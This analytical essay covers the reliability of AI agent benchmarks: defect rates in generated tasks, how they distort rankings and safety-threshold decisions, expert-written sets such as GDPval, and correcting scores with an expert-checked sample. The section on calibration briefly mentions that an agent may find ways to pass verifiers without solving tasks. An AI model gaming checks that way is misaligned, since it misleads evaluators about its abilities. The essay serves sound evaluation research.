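This is good enough for a rough ranking. If the defective tasks fail every attempt, every agent loses the same share of its score and the order stays the same. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to between 8.3 and 9.4. Even without defective tasks, two agents that score near 50 percent on 500 tasks need to be about 6 points apart before the difference is clear.

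The risk is greater if one agent passes defective tasks that another fails, perhaps because it misreads instructions in the same way as the generator. If 17.4 percent of the tasks are defective and one agent's pass rate on them is 40 percentage points higher than its rival's, it gains an undeserved advantage of about 7 points in overall score. Anyone ranking two close competitors should therefore review the tasks on which their results differ. If those tasks make up 15 percent of the set, the review covers 75 tasks and takes about 150 hours.

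The sample is sufficient for tracking progress while scores are fairly low. If the defective tasks reject every correct attempt, the highest possible score is between 82.6 and 94.5 percent. A rise from 30 to 50 percent on the same tasks is clearly real, but an agent stuck at 82 percent may have reached the limit of its ability or of the benchmark. Replacing the tasks makes scores harder to compare, because each new batch has its own defect rate. An agent with a true success rate of 60 percent would score 56.7 percent on a batch with 5.5 percent defects and 49.6 percent on one with 17.4 percent. Without a fresh sample from each batch, a developer could mistake the lower score for a decline in ability.

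A sample of 100 is not enough for a safety decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete half of a set of hazardous tasks, and the model's true rate is 58 percent. With defect rates in this range, its score could be from 48 to 55 percent, so the developer might wrongly leave the safeguards out. OpenAI uses evaluations in deployment decisions and warns that flawed ones can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Ruling out a defect rate above 1 percent would take about 300 reviewed tasks without a single defect, and by then it makes sense to review all 500. Reviewers should look hardest for errors that would make the model seem safe, which means examining every failure in a test of dangerous abilities and every pass in a test where passing is supposed to show safe behaviour.

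### Who should write the tasks

OpenAI wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. The parts of harvested tasks often do not fit together, a problem developers can avoid by writing tasks for this purpose, with people overseeing the work throughout. OpenAI also favours writing benchmarks privately, as was done for GDPval, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

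Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They began with the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, then chose well-paid occupations in which people work mostly on a computer. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually some source files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Models screened the tasks, and people then reviewed each one an average of five times.

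GDPval uses experts in each occupation instead of an automatic verifier. They see the model's work and a professional's work without labels and choose the better one. This avoids rejecting a good solution merely because it differs from a stored answer, but experts must grade every new model's work. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks in the public subset, and three experts graded each attempt. The resulting 1,980 comparisons took over an hour each on average, so grading one model could take about 2,000 hours, or less if graders ranked several models' work together.

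The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. The grader comes close to replacing an individual expert, but much of what it has to predict is the experts' taste, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. OpenAI has published the instructions and source files for the 220 tasks, which weakens the protection they had from being written privately.

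OpenAI's audits are strong evidence against harvested tasks, but they do not compare those tasks with ones written by experts. People wrote the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks to test agents, and nearly a third still needed repair, though not always because of how they were written. Coverage is a better reason to have experts write tasks. Experts know about work that has left no public record, and they can tell whether a finished document would be useful to an employer.

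Expert-written benchmarks can also grow, though slowly. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, for which Snorkel AI created 83 more tasks in the style of GDPval, covering 36 new occupations. The median task should take an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks. The extension is useful, but SCALECUA can generate 83 candidate tasks in a few minutes.

Keren and colleagues argue for renewing benchmarks automatically because manual writing is costly and prone to error, and agents now reach top scores on benchmarks faster than people can replace them. A generator can produce a harder set whenever the old one stops being useful. In their results, agents' success rates averaged 30 percent lower on the longer half of the generated tasks than on the shorter half, and 43 percent lower on the half with more changes to the database. Builders could therefore make future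 sets harder by asking for longer sequences or more changes.

The evidence that these tasks are correct is weaker. The solvability check let some invalid tasks through, and the team inspected by hand only the tasks that no agent had solved. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested how much the results depend on the model that drafts each task. TASTE renews tasks inside an environment that people designed, so a benchmark of hospital administration would first need a simulated hospital.

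Automatic renewal can also make tasks too hard for current models. EnactToM's generator analyzes tasks that current models failed and produces similar ones. On the resulting hard set, none of the seven models passed any task in all three of its runs, and their average pass rates were between 3.3 and 8.3 percent. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the lowest average on the standard set and the highest on the hard one, though some of its runs were missing and counted as failures. The differences on the hard set are mostly within the margin of error, so the set shows that these models coordinate badly but is of little use for ranking them.

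Cai and colleagues automated only part of the work for their laboratory benchmark. People chose the papers and experts reviewed the tasks, but the generated tasks turned out to be much easier than the physicists' own. The team therefore treats the generated set as evidence that the supply of tasks can grow, not as a direct extension of the original benchmark.

The timing of the expert's work may explain part of the gap. An expert supervised every stage of the original tasks but saw the generated ones only when they were complete. A reviewer can reject a finished task because its question is too narrow, but broadening the question would mean starting again. Experts would probably contribute more by choosing the question as well as the paper before a model writes the task. This division of work seems best for most benchmarks, and paying experts to write the tasks themselves is worthwhile where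 success depends on professional judgment or the work has left no public record.

### Which steps need people

People should decide what counts as success, because that depends on what the benchmark is for. In one EnactToM task, the written goal requires a fridge to be open and one agent to know this, but the main score depends only on the fridge. In one run, an agent opened the fridge and told nobody, which satisfied that part of the score, although the researchers describe the silence as a failure of coordination. It is workable either to score the fridge alone or to require the knowledge as well, and no program can determine which rule the builders should want.

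Once people have made such a decision, models can often apply it. Early EnactToM tasks gave agents private hints, such as whom to ask and whom to tell. Agents that followed the hints did very well without having to work out what their partners knew. These tasks were clear and solvable, so a generator had no basis for marking them as faulty. The researchers banned such hints and had the judging models enforce the ban. When the researchers relaxed the ban, the average pass rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 percent.

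Disputed cases also need human review. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers rejected the flags on nearly a quarter of the flagged tasks, so acting on every flag would have changed or removed many sound tasks. If two readings of an instruction are both reasonable, another model's output does not establish which one the task's builder meant. It is usually best to rewrite the instruction so that it has only one reasonable reading.

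People should also audit the random sample themselves, because models that share a mistake will all approve the same defective task. Reviewers should draw the sample before looking at any model's flags and judge each task before reading a model's assessment of it.

Models are now good at producing candidate tasks. SCALECUA can generate about 35,000 a day, and reviewing one day's output at two hours per task would take one person about 35 years. Models also set up environments well when the software already exists, as RepoLaunch's builds showed. Designing a new simulated business is different because somebody has to decide its rules.

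Models can also flag problems if builders use more than one model. Juneja and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 seldom objected to hints that gave away the plan, while Kimi-K2.5 accepted constraints that had no effect on the task. They therefore required both models to approve. Trial runs catch defects that neither model would find by reading. Without screening by a trial run in which agents have all the information, 51 percent of the generated tasks were impossible to complete.

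### Calibrating a large set with a small one

Experts can check a small part of a generated benchmark thoroughly, and builders can then use it to correct scores on the whole. Suppose experts choose 100 of the 500 tasks at random and repair their verifiers. An agent attempts all 500 tasks under the original instructions. The original verifiers grade every attempt, and the repaired ones grade the 100 again. The corrected score is

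*S* + (*E* − *V*),

where *S* is the share of all 500 attempts that the original verifiers pass, and *V* and *E* are the shares of the 100 that the original and repaired verifiers pass. If *S* is 60 percent, *V* is 58 and *E* is 64, the corrected score is 66 percent. When experts find a task that has no right answer, they leave it out of *E* but keep it in *V*, and the result then estimates the agent's success on sound tasks.

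How much this helps depends on how accurate the original verifiers are. In Lv and colleagues' audit of 160 attempts, the verifiers passed 111 and the experts judged 117 correct, so the correction would be 3.75 points. Verifiers and experts disagreed on 28 attempts, which makes the correction uncertain by about 6.5 points either way, even with an unlimited number of generated tasks. Using only the experts' 160 verdicts would give an uncertainty of 6.9 points. Giving the automatic verdicts less weight would reduce the uncertainty to about 5.6 points, which is still a small improvement for running thousands of extra tasks.

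The uncertainty falls to about 3.5 points when verifiers disagree with experts on only 5 percent of attempts. Experts alone would have to grade about 630 attempts to match that. Builders should therefore measure how often verifiers and experts agree on a small sample before paying to run a large set.

The correction is valid only if the checked tasks are a random sample. If experts pick the tasks that are easiest to check, *E* − *V* will probably be too small. The correction also assumes that the experts' verdicts are right, which is reasonable for the contents of a database but doubtful for the quality of a slide deck, given the 71 percent agreement in GDPval.

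Each agent needs its own correction, because a strong agent makes different mistakes from a weak one and may find shortcuts that the weak one misses. This takes little work once the repaired verifiers exist, since they can grade each new agent automatically, but people should still read some of its attempts in case it has found a way to pass them without solving the task. Each new batch of tasks or change to the generator requires a new sample.

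Calibration corrects the verdicts without changing which tasks the benchmark contains. If a generator writes only narrow questions, the corrected score accurately measures only how well agents answer narrow questions. Builders can detect this narrowness only by comparing the generated tasks with tasks that experts chose independently. Cai and colleagues could make that comparison because they also had the physicists' tasks. From the generated set alone, they could easily have concluded that the agents were nearly ready to run experiments.
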